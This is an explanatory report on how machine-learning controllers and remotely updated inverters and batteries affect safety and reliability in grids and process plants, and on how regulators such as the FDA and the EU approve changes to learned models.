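The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages 90 percent of the state's electricity demand. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools that ERCOT uses in real time. One forecasts how much charge the batteries on the grid will hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible customers. Both appear on a web platform for analysts. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in the dispatch program's input data. The existing rule-based checks could miss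 some of these errors for more than six months.

That delay shows how a model could affect control without directly controlling anything. If a learned forecast went straight into the dispatch program, a bad forecast would change the output of power stations without anyone approving the change. Operators might notice a large error quickly, but a small one could persist for months.

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes further uses of AI that PJM tried, several of which it dropped. One model forecast electricity exchanged with neighbouring grids and performed very well on some connections, but PJM ended the project because no staff were available to maintain it. Another project detected unusual demand as a storm moved across the region, but PJM had no practical use for the results because they did not indicate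 how operators should respond. Neither equipment life nor certification stopped these projects.

PJM's researchers also developed a method for deciding which customers to disconnect when several lines are at risk at once, as happened during a storm in 2022. The method used machine learning to generate options, and it passed its tests, but PJM's staff thought an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it out. Human review makes sense here because such decisions are rare and the model has few past examples to learn from.

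International evidence is similar but older. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, draws on a survey from late 2022 and early 2023 of 109 participants, 58 of them grid operators. CIGRE chose five uses to study in detail: renewable energy forecasts, checks on grid stability, alarm management, visual inspection and relief of overloaded lines. The paper presents them mainly as support for people in control rooms.

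Grid protection already uses a neural network for a narrow task, helping to decide when to restore a line after conventional protection has cleared a fault. If the fault is on one of the line's three conductors, a relay can disconnect that conductor briefly and then reconnect it. Current induced by the other two may keep a small arc burning, and reconnecting too early brings the fault back. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), from PSRC, a committee of relay engineers, lists a network that detects whether the arc has gone out among the existing applications. Most of the other uses it lists, such as predicting instability and controlling a wide area with reinforcement learning, are still emerging.

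### More demands on the same shutdown

An optimizer can make a plant more dangerous even if it never changes the protection system. Production is often most profitable close to a limit, and an optimizer that keeps the process steadier lets the owner run the plant closer to that limit.

Suppose a tank normally runs at 18 bar and the shutdown acts at 20. About once a year, a sticking valve raises the pressure by 1.5 bar, and once in ten years a larger upset raises it by 2.5 bar. At 18 bar, only the larger upset reaches the limit, so the shutdown has to act once in ten years. The optimizer then holds the pressure so steadily that the owner raises the normal pressure to 19 bar. At 19 bar, both upsets reach the limit, so the shutdown has to act about once a year.

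The accident rate is the number of demands a year multiplied by the probability that the shutdown fails:

| | Demands per year | Probability of failure | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the optimizer | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | One per 1,000 years |
| With the optimizer | 1 | 1 in 100 | One per 100 years |
| With the optimizer and a better shutdown | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | One per 1,000 years |

Accidents become ten times more frequent, although the shutdown works as well as before and its certificates are still correct. To restore the original risk, the owner would have to upgrade the shutdown to the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

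The multiplication is slightly too pessimistic when demands are as frequent as tests. As before, yearly tests and a failure probability of 1 in 100 mean one hidden fault in 50 years. With one demand a year on average, a demand would occur before the next test for about 37 percent of those faults. That gives one accident in about 136 years, still more than seven times the original rate. If demands became any more frequent, engineers would have to assess the shutdown against the hourly failure rates instead.

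The owner is supposed to catch this problem by revisiting the hazard analysis before raising the normal pressure. Engineers can miss it if the target pressure moves gradually within a range approved years earlier for a human operator, who seldom used its upper end.

Counting shutdowns gives a later warning. The chance of two or more in two years is under 2 percent at the old rate and about 60 percent at the new one, so two in that time would be good evidence that something had changed. An owner who kept count would therefore probably notice within two years, but would have run the extra risk in the meantime.

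An optimizer can reduce demands instead. If it had cut the sticking valve's effect from 1.5 to 0.8 bar, the tank could have run at 19 bar without extra shutdowns from that cause. Whether a learned controller makes the plant safer depends on how the owner uses the steadier control. Companies' published energy and output figures do not include the number of shutdowns.

### When tripping is the danger

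The calculation assumes that stopping is safe. That is true of the tank, but people depend on grids and water networks continuing to run.

If 40 factories each use 50 megawatts and shut down once a year at unrelated times, the grid loses 50 megawatts of demand about every nine days, which it can easily absorb. But if all 40 use the same optimizer, a faulty update could push them past a shutdown limit in the same minute. The grid would lose 2,000 megawatts of demand at once, its frequency would jump, and protective systems might disconnect generators. In both cases, each factory shuts down once a year and each shutdown works as designed, so an assessor who examined the factories one at a time would find no difference.

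Conventional equipment has already caused a smaller event of this kind. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia disturbed the voltage, and about 60 data centres switched to their own backup power at almost the same time, which was the right choice for each of them. The grid lost around 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds. Operators had to reduce generation, but the grid stayed up.

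Model predictive control is less likely than a shared learned optimizer to fail at every site at once, because engineers fit a separate model to each plant. A vendor that trained one optimizer and sold it to hundreds of sites would avoid that work, but a single flaw could affect all of them. The vendor could reduce this risk by updating a few sites first and waiting for problems to appear before updating the rest. Conventional limits at each site would help only if they kept the process running, for instance by returning to the last good setpoint instead of shutting down.

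### Other rules for this layer

Uncertified software must still satisfy other rules, but few of them restrict how a model calculates setpoints. The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued in December 2025 comes closest to doing so. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the software's response. It also advises owners to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI.

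A person cannot meaningfully approve every action of a fast optimizer. The chiller software chose 12 settings every five minutes, or 3,456 a day. An operator who had to confirm each one would soon stop reading them. Supervising the overall behaviour is more realistic, but CISA warns that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

CISA is firmer about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. But an owner can describe the choice of a target pressure as an economic decision, even if that pressure determines how often the shutdown system has to act.

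HSE has more influence over hazardous chemical sites in Britain. It treats a learning system that directly controls a process as novel and expects an adequate assessment of the risks. Its guidance was written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, so it may soon be hard to defend calling a method novel when it has run a distillation column for years. A site's owner still has to convince the regulator that the plant is safe, and an inspector can ask how the optimizer changes the demand on the shutdown systems.

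NERC's operating standards for the North American grid mostly govern results. Transmission operators have to keep the grid within its limits, employ certified staff and assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. A utility may use a neural network to help meet these duties, but is responsible if relying on the network causes a violation. The threat of penalties encourages caution, but nobody has to approve the model beforehand. ERCOT lists NERC's limits on cloud services among its obstacles to machine learning, along with poor data and a shortage of trained staff.

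The EU's AI Act classifies safety components in utilities as high-risk, although the EU has postponed the resulting duties. The Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A model that chooses setpoints to save energy does not fit that description well, and the category does not include chemical plants or refineries.

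The Act's formal definition is broader and includes any component whose failure endangers health, safety or property. That could cover an optimizer that drives a gas network past its pressure limit. An owner could argue that independent protection would prevent the harm, so the optimizer's failure alone endangers nobody. Courts or regulators will have to decide how much weight to give each text.

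The introductory text gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component. Oddly, under the narrow reading, a model that monitors the pressure at a booster station and warns the operator could therefore be high-risk, while a model that sets the pressure might not be.

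## Inverters, batteries and cloud-controlled devices that change quickly

Refineries and chemical plants add optimizers to equipment that lasts for decades, but the grid now also contains millions of devices that change much faster. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines are called inverter-based resources because they connect to the grid through inverters, which are power electronics controlled by software. Many of the smaller ones are in customers' homes and, like car chargers and other controllable loads there, count as distributed energy resources. Manufacturers can often change these devices' behavior over the internet, so a trained model can control them before old equipment wears out, and usually without a safety assessor's approval.

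### How an inverter decides what to do

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. Its software measures the grid's voltage, calculates the timing of the wave and sets how much current to send. A conventional generator's heavy rotor resists sudden changes in frequency regardless of its software, but an inverter's response depends mostly on its program and settings.

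The US standard for small generators, IEEE 1547, includes these typical default settings for high voltage:

| Voltage at the inverter | Response |
|---|---|
| 98 to 102 percent of normal | No correction |
| 102 to 108 percent | Absorb reactive power, rising to 44 percent of the inverter's rating |
| Above 110 percent for 2 seconds | Disconnect |
| Above 120 percent for 0.16 seconds | Disconnect |

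Reactive power is the part of an alternating current that carries no net energy. An inverter can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power or raise it by supplying reactive power. At 105 percent of normal voltage, this inverter would absorb reactive power equal to 22 percent of its rating. This voltage correction is off by default, so the utility has to ask for it. Similar settings determine when the inverter disconnects because of abnormal frequency.

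Disconnecting an inverter from the grid protects equipment and prevents the inverter from keeping a broken line live while people repair it. But if thousands of inverters disconnect during a brief disturbance, the lost power can make it worse. Engineers therefore want inverters to stay connected through short disturbances, or "ride through" them, which often requires changing only a few settings.

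### 800,000 inverters in one day

In 2015 Enphase, which makes small inverters that attach to individual solar panels, remotely changed the settings that determine when about 800,000 of its inverters in Hawaii disconnect from the grid. Under the old settings, the inverters shut down at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. Under the new ones, they tolerate a wider range and wait longer before disconnecting. IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu* reports that Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric made the change in a single day. Enphase's cloud system already communicated with every device every five minutes, so the company only had to send new parameters.

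The one-day figure comes from an Enphase director, and the company's announcement gives no duration. IEEE Spectrum places all the devices on Oahu, while Enphase refers to Hawaii as a whole. Enphase later said there were about 25,000 systems across Hawaiian Electric's service areas, or 32 inverters per system. Together the inverters could supply up to 140 megawatts, compared with 180 megawatts for the state's largest fossil-fuel plant, according to Greentech Media's *Can Microinverters Stabilize Hawaii’s Shaky Grid?*.

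Enphase estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars by not sending technicians. A saving of $20 million would be $800 per system, a plausible cost for a house visit. Germany had to make a similar change largely by hand. Many of its older solar inverters disconnected as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, so a small rise could have switched off gigawatts of solar power at once. Starting in 2012, German grid companies spent over two years arranging visits to more than 300,000 systems.

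The single day in Hawaii does not include the time Enphase and the utility spent working out the new settings. The update also could not make the installed inverters produce reactive power to regulate voltage, because the hardware lacked that ability. Customers who wanted that function had to wait for the next model. Testing was already slower than updating in California, where utilities were still waiting for test procedures before they could use newer inverter functions that the state had approved the previous December.

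People chose the Hawaiian settings without machine learning. But Enphase could install new firmware over the same connection, and by 2015 it had nearly 8 million inverters worldwide.

### From a cloud platform to a home battery

A company called an aggregator can combine many home devices and sell their output as if they were one power station. Suppose a utility asks an aggregator for 20 megawatts between 6 and 8 pm. The aggregator manages 10,000 home batteries, each of which stores 13.5 kilowatt-hours and can deliver 5 kilowatts. One command could travel like this:

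1. The cloud platform forecasts how much electricity each household will use and how much charge its battery will hold at 6 pm. It sets aside the reserve that the owner wants for power cuts.
2. It finds 8,000 batteries with enough charge and assigns each one 2.5 kilowatts, which will use 5 kilowatt-hours over the two hours.
3. It sends the command over the internet to a small computer in each home, which passes it to the battery's inverter.
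4. The inverter checks the battery's charge and temperature and the grid's voltage, then raises its output to 2.5 kilowatts if all are within limits.
5. The home computer reports the measured output. If 400 homes have lost their connection, the platform sees only 19 megawatts and raises the other 7,600 batteries to about 2.63 kilowatts.

This is closed-loop control at the supervisory level, while the inverter still handles the fast electrical control. For some grid services, the devices respond without a command. In Europe, a battery that provides the fastest reserve responds directly to the grid frequency and must deliver its full contribution within 30 seconds of a large deviation.

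Where these systems use machine learning, it is usually for forecasting. Tesla, for example, says that its Autobidder software for batteries uses machine learning to predict prices, demand and generation, and then decides when to charge and discharge. Owners may approve the programme when they sign up, but they don't approve each new version of the forecast.

A forecasting flaw shared across a large fleet can produce a much larger total error than independent errors in each home. Suppose the forecast for each of 10,000 homes is typically wrong by 1 kilowatt. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by √10,000 × 1 kilowatt, or 0.1 megawatts. If a flaw in the model makes every forecast wrong by 1 kilowatt in the same direction, the total is wrong by 10 megawatts. Local limits might not prevent this, because every battery could still be operating within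 its permitted range.

### How fast the fleets are growing

The world had more than 2,000 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2024. Batteries started later but have grown faster. In the United States, large grid batteries grew from about 1.5 gigawatts at the end of 2020 to more than 26 gigawatts four years later. Batteries are still rare in some places, such as Portugal, where EPRI (2025) put battery capacity at 0.01 gigawatts, compared with 3.9 gigawatts of solar.

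Fleets that someone can dispatch remotely are smaller and grow more slowly. The research company Wood Mackenzie estimated that aggregators and utilities in North America could call on 37.5 gigawatts at customers' sites in 2025, about 14 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the total would double in a little over five years. The 37.5 gigawatts include thermostats and industrial loads as well as batteries, and customers can refuse some requests, so the estimate overstates how much a cloud platform can directly control.

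Inverters in homes and solar plants often last 10 to 15 years, although Enphase offers a 25-year warranty on many of its devices. Home batteries commonly have warranties of 10 to 15 years. If inverters last 12 years and their ages are evenly spread, owners replace 42 percent of them in five years, about twice the estimate for relays.

Growth also lowers the average age of a fleet. By 2025 Enphase had shipped more than 80 million inverters, ten times its 2015 total, so the total grew by an average of about 26 percent a year. If a fleet grows by 25 percent a year and loses no devices, two thirds of its devices are less than five years old. A manufacturer that added a trained model to its new products could soon have it in most of its fleet, even without updating older devices.

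### Five gigawatts against three

The European Union's rules for operating transmission grids require operators in continental Europe to keep enough of the fastest reserve to cover at least a sudden loss or surplus of 3,000 megawatts, which the rules call the "reference incident". If 600,000 devices of 5 kilowatts each switched from full output to zero at once, they would cause a loss of that size.

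This comparison assumes that every device is running at full power. If the batteries were discharging at 40 percent of full power on average, losing a million of them would remove 2 gigawatts from the grid, and losing solar panels at night would remove nothing. But batteries can also reverse direction. If 300,000 of them, less than a third of the fleet, switched from charging at 5 kilowatts to discharging at 5 kilowatts, the balance between supply and demand would shift by 3 gigawatts.

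The devices would also have to be on the same grid and share the same fault or the same faulty command. A manufacturer with a million devices may have sold them on several continents, and an aggregator may stagger its commands. Sending an update to 1 percent of the fleet first would put only 50 megawatts at risk.

Losing 3 gigawatts does not necessarily collapse the grid. In July 2021 a wildfire briefly split the European grid, and about 3.8 gigawatts of small and medium-sized generation in Spain and Portugal disconnected automatically, according to New Power's *Wild fire caused European ‘grid split’ event in July*. Some customers lost power, but the Iberian grid survived. In April 2025 the same grid collapsed after losing about 2.5 gigawatts. Frequency reserves cannot correct every problem, and the location and cause of a loss matter as well as its size.

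### When inverters make the same mistake

Inverters at separate plants can fail together, as they have in North America. NERC analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which solar and other inverter-based plants unexpectedly reduced their output. NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* puts the combined reduction at nearly 15,000 megawatts, an average of nearly 1,500 per disturbance. About 10,000 megawatts of the total came between 2020 and 2024. NERC notes that the increase coincides with growth in the number of inverters, so the figures don't show that individual plants became less reliable.

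In the first of these disturbances, in August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on transmission lines, and nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar output disappeared. The short circuits distorted the voltage wave, and many inverters misread the distortion as a drop in the grid's frequency, which had barely changed. Those inverters disconnected, accounting for about 700 megawatts of the loss. Extra inverters of the same design would not have helped because they would have shared the same fault, as identical channels in a reactor do.

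*Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, from the regional reliability body MRO, explains that normal planning studies either failed to predict these losses or could not reproduce them afterwards. Planners rely on mathematical models of each plant, and these did not match how the equipment behaved.

Finding a problem did not always lead to a quick repair either. Solar plants around Odessa, Texas, lost about 1,100 megawatts of output in May 2021 after a fault at another power plant. Thirteen months later, another fault in the area cut solar output by about 1,700 megawatts, and some of the causes were the same.

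Plant owners may be unable to make the repairs themselves, because only the manufacturer can change some settings. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* advises owners to adjust the settings they can and work with the manufacturer on the rest. Yet many solar plant owners told NERC that they had no access to critical settings, according to pv magazine USA's *Level 3 alert for solar inverters from nation’s power grid reliability council* (2025). In Hawaii, one manufacturer had access to every device and worked with the utility, so the correction took a day once they had agreed on it.

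These disturbances show that identical software in thousands of devices can turn a local fault into a regional one. The same could happen with a trained model. However, the disturbances involved conventional software at large plants, so they are not evidence about learned controllers or home batteries.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member inquiry of experts from grid operators and regulators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single root cause. The voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

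The trouble began when the grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the inquiry traced the first oscillation to unstable power converters in one area of southern Spain. The second was a known pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other. Operators stopped both by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage.

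Soon after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. They were operating at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to output. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 units at 50 megawatts, so the voltage would rise. In voltage-control mode, the same plant could absorb more as the voltage rose.

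The plants were following the rules. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains that Spain required renewable generators to use a fixed power factor. EPRI adds that Spain had for many years also required them to be capable of voltage control, but the grid operator was not due to start using that capability until late 2025. If the operator had already been using it, the inverters' software could have helped to hold the voltage down.

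Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:18, three groups of disconnections removed 355, 727 and 928 megawatts of generation. Smaller losses and a rise in net demand brought the total to about 2.5 gigawatts. Some plants disconnected at voltages the rules required them to withstand. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems disconnected customers as designed but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

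Conventional equipment contributed too. Several large conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than required. Operators had to switch shunt reactors, which lower voltage, by hand and had no time to connect the ones still available. Spain also allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators could disconnect, while most of Europe kept to 420. The inquiry's simulations showed that even much higher inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy rotors provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

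The role of home solar is less certain. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop systems disconnected as the voltage rose, but local grid companies had no production data for generators under 1 megawatt. Investigators therefore depended on the manufacturers' data to learn what thousands of devices had done, and the manufacturers provided it voluntarily, according to pv magazine.

PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports that ENTSO-E's president said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. That is fair to the technology, but the way inverter-based plants were set up contributed to the blackout. The inquiry's main findings do not list a remote update or machine learning as a cause.

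### What the rules check

Most of the rules for these devices apply to the device or the plant, not to the cloud software that sends the commands.

| Control | What it checks | Does it cover cloud software? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory type test | A sample inverter's response to voltage and frequency | No |
| European grid code | A generator's behaviour at its grid connection | No |
| NERC's inverter standards | Whether large plants stay connected, and how owners deal with failures | Only through its effect on the plant |
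| European reserve test | Whether a group of devices delivers the reserve it offers | Only through the group's response |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security of a product and the remote services it needs | Yes, but only its security |

In a type test, a laboratory connects a sample inverter to a simulated grid, varies the voltage and frequency, and checks the response. This can detect a wrong disconnection threshold, but not a cloud model that makes a million correctly working batteries charge at the same moment.

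Grid codes make such behaviour a condition of connection. European countries first wrote their own codes, and EPRI found significant differences between those of Germany, France, Spain and Italy, which an EU-wide code later addressed. The Iberian inquiry has called for the smallest solar systems to ride through high voltage as well, but its recommendations are voluntary.

In North America, NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) urged grid companies and plant owners to tighten their technical requirements and studies. Binding standards are following. MRO's *Risk 5 Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* describes PRC-029-1, which requires plants to stay connected during disturbances, and PRC-030-1, which requires owners to find, analyse and correct unexpected losses of output. Industry voting on a third standard, on checking the models that planners use, ended in October 2025.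 These standards apply to plants of roughly 20 megawatts or more on the high-voltage grid. An aggregator could control 20 megawatts of home batteries without owning any plant that the standards cover.

Security rules come closer to covering cloud platforms. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers remote data processing that a product needs to function, which should include many manufacturers' platforms. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses since September 2026, and most of their other duties start in December 2027. Since May 2025, Lithuania has also restricted remote access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts by manufacturers from countries it considers a threat. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors across the EU. Meeting these security and vendor rules does not ensure that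 a platform's forecasts are accurate.

None of these rules requires anyone to examine how an aggregator trained or tested a model. The European test for reserve providers comes closest, because it checks how the whole group of devices responds under whatever software controls it. A grid operator has up to three months to evaluate a complete application. It must reassess the group at least every five years and whenever the requirements or equipment change.

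The rules for the fastest reserve also limit any single unit to 5 percent of the total, so that one failure cannot remove too much of it. For a 3,000-megawatt reserve, the limit is 150 megawatts. The limit applies to units with one grid connection, so it does not cover a fleet of home batteries, which counts as a group with many connections. But a grid operator can impose extra conditions on a group or exclude it for technical reasons, so the operator could set its own limit on how much reserve depends on one cloud platform.

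The reassessment rule has a similar gap. It refers to changes in equipment, and an aggregator could argue that a newly trained model is not equipment. If the grid operator agreed, an aggregator that retrained its model every night could use more than 1,800 versions between assessments.

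## Approving future model updates in advance

An aggregator can retrain its forecasting model every night because no rule requires approval for each version. The maker of a certified safety function has much less freedom, since under IEC 61508 its engineers must return to the earliest step that a change affects. Suppose a manufacturer retrains its model every month and an assessor takes three months to review each version. By the time the assessor approves the January version, the manufacturer has three newer ones. To use every version, it would have to pay for twelve reviews a year, and the model in use would still always be three months out of date. Most manufacturers would probably pay for one review and freeze the model.

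A frozen model is easier to test, but it can't adapt when conditions change. If a factory closes and a developer builds 2,000 homes, a model trained on earlier water demand will keep predicting the old pattern. The owner may also discover a fault in the model and be unable to fix it until an assessor approves the repair.

Medical regulators faced this problem before industrial ones. Feng, Emerson and Simon explained in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only models that did not change and reviewed later updates separately. The FDA now also accepts a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get specified future changes approved along with the device.

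### How the FDA approves a future change

The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer does not need a new application for a change that follows an approved plan, even if the change would normally require one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for devices that use AI, and the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

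- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, and whether a person or the software itself will carry it out.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

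The FDA wants a plan to cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan might allow retraining on new data, or let the software read images from another make of scanner, but it can't change the device's intended use. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what the software may change.

If a new version fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, and lowering the pass mark generally requires a new application. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

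When a manufacturer follows its plan, the FDA does not review each version. A later application for another change must summarize the updates, but the FDA does not intend to judge them again.

The law limits the use of unreviewed updates as the standard for new products. Many US medical devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

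### An update to software that reads lung scans

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024, along with an early form of change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe the update to version 2. Some of them work for the manufacturer, Imvaria, which proceeded as follows:

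1. It made one change that the plan allowed, adding a second neural network that considers a patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan.
2. It trained this network on the same group of patients as version 1, none of whom were in the final test.
3. It ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorization.
4. It checked that version 2 met the original pass marks and was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, both for patients with the disease and for those without it.
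5. It kept version 1 for patients whose records lack the extra information, as 29 of the 300 did.

| Correct results | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 83 patients with the disease | 34 | 37 |
| 217 patients without it | 188 | 191 |

Version 2 passed, but the evidence that it is better is weak. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. Ten coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 11 percent of the time. The developers already knew how version 1 had performed on these patients, so the test was less independent than one on new patients would have been.

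The 10-point margin is generous too. Version 1 found 41 percent of the patients with the disease, and the original pass mark was only 30 percent. A version that found 32 percent could pass if the test included enough patients.

### What happens after many updates

A test like this becomes less reliable when a manufacturer repeats it often. Suppose every monthly version is just bad enough that it should fail, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one bad version passes within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Feng and colleagues therefore treat update approvals as one series of statistical tests and measure the bad approvals across the whole series.

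They also study "bio-creep", in which each version is slightly worse than the last but close enough to pass. If each monthly version is allowed to miss 10 percent more faults than the one before, the number of missed faults can triple in a year, because 1.1¹² is about 3.1. Comparing every version with the one the regulator originally approved prevents this.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a 2020 paper, points out that the usual methods of statistical control work only if the data keep coming from the same conditions. This is a serious limit because changing conditions are one of the main reasons to retrain a model.

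### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or 17 percent, had a plan, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December of that year, so the share may have risen since. A plan only permits updates, so the count does not show how many manufacturers have made any.

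Public information about these plans is often incomplete. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, but manufacturers can withhold trade secrets. Many summaries also omit basic facts about the original tests. In the same group of 168 devices, 43 percent of summaries reported the patients' sex and 15 percent their race or ethnicity. The FDA issues no new decision when a manufacturer makes a planned update, so outsiders depend largely on what the manufacturer publishes.

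### Planned changes in European law

The EU's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems, including AI safety components in utilities. A provider must reassess such a system after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in the first assessment, so a provider that planned for it there could probably replace a frozen model every month without a new assessment.

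*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes the American and European procedures as very similar, because in both a manufacturer submits its planned changes and may make them after approval. The procedures are less similar for utilities, because the EU AI Act lets providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own systems. A vendor could therefore write the plan, declare it adequate and then assess every new version itself.

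The provider also decides how broad to make the first assessment, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A broader assessment allows more updates without reassessment. CERRE wants official guidance with examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. The duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect, so nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will interpret the rule.

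In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and strengthened the case for leaving energy-saving setpoint models out of the high-risk rules. Under the amendment, software used solely for purposes such as performance optimization is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A pump model would be harder to exclude if its mistakes could leave fire hydrants without pressure.

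### Approving a vehicle maker's process

Under UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, vehicle regulators audit how a manufacturer develops, records and delivers software updates. They then certify that process for up to three years.

The manufacturer decides whether each update affects anything, such as the brakes, that the authority checked when it approved the vehicle. If so, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority; otherwise, it can release the update. When an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

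The certificate does not approve any changes in advance, so a retrained braking model would probably still need the authority's consent. The weak point is that the manufacturer itself decides which updates matter. Boeing's own rating of the hazard from MCAS was a similar weak point.

### A hypothetical plan for a pump model

None of the energy, industrial or nuclear safety rules described so far has an equivalent of the FDA's plan, and there seems to be no prominent proposal for one. The closest European provisions are the AI Act's rule and the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification, which CERRE says is similar.

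The plan below is for a hypothetical case in which a water regulator requires approval for models that choose target pressures, and a vendor wants to retrain one such model every month for 200 booster stations.

| Subject | Hypothetical terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the same network once a month on new data from the same sensors |
| Fixed limits | Conventional code keeps the target between 4 and 6 bar and lets it move by at most 0.1 bar a minute |
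| Safety test | Pressure at the far end of the zone never falls below 2 bar in 1,000 simulated ordinary days or in separate simulations of fires and burst mains |
| Energy test | Energy use is no more than 2 percent above that of the originally approved version |
| Trial | The new version runs at two stations for two weeks |
| Rollback | The station returns to the previous version if the far-end pressure stays below 2 bar for five minutes, then to a fixed target of 5 bar if the problem continues |

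The safety test can't rule out occasional failures. By the calculation used for SILs, 1,000 days without a failure show with 95 percent confidence only that the model fails on fewer than three days in 1,000. That limit still allows about one day of failure a year at each station, or 219 across all 200. The vendor could lower the limit for all stations combined to about two a year by simulating 100,000 days, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulator resembles real pipes and customers.

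The trial adds 28 days of real operation across the two stations. It has a 95 percent chance of revealing a problem that occurs on one day in ten, but only a 7 percent chance of revealing one that occurs once a year. It therefore protects the other 198 stations from frequent problems more than from rare ones.

The vendor would need new approval to widen the pressure range, add weather forecasts as an input or let the model set pump speeds directly. It would also need approval to relax a test. If the March version let the pressure fall to 1.9 bar in the simulator, the vendor could not lower the test's limit to 1.8 bar and release that version without approval.

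Even updates that follow their approved plans can interact badly. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one program estimates a patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. A permitted update to the first program can make the second less reliable, even though the second hasn't changed. In a water network, a retrained model at one station might draw more water each morning and lower the pressure at the next station. If that station's model had never encountered such low pressure, it could respond badly. The regulator could require the utility to test connected stations together, but the monthly update would then take longer.

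### Continued review or trust in a process

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that these plans make regulation more efficient without weakening oversight of patient safety. The argument is strongest for repairs. If the pump model handled burst mains badly, the vendor could retrain it on more examples, test it and finish the trial within weeks. Without a plan, all 200 stations might have to run with the fault during another full review.

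On the less favourable reading, the regulator reviews the tests once, then trusts the manufacturer to run them honestly and interpret them well. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) notes that the FDA's approach could allow systems that keep changing into clinics without ongoing regulatory review. A reviewer who examined each version might notice a problem that the protocol does not test for, such as a mistake in the requirements like the one behind MCAS.

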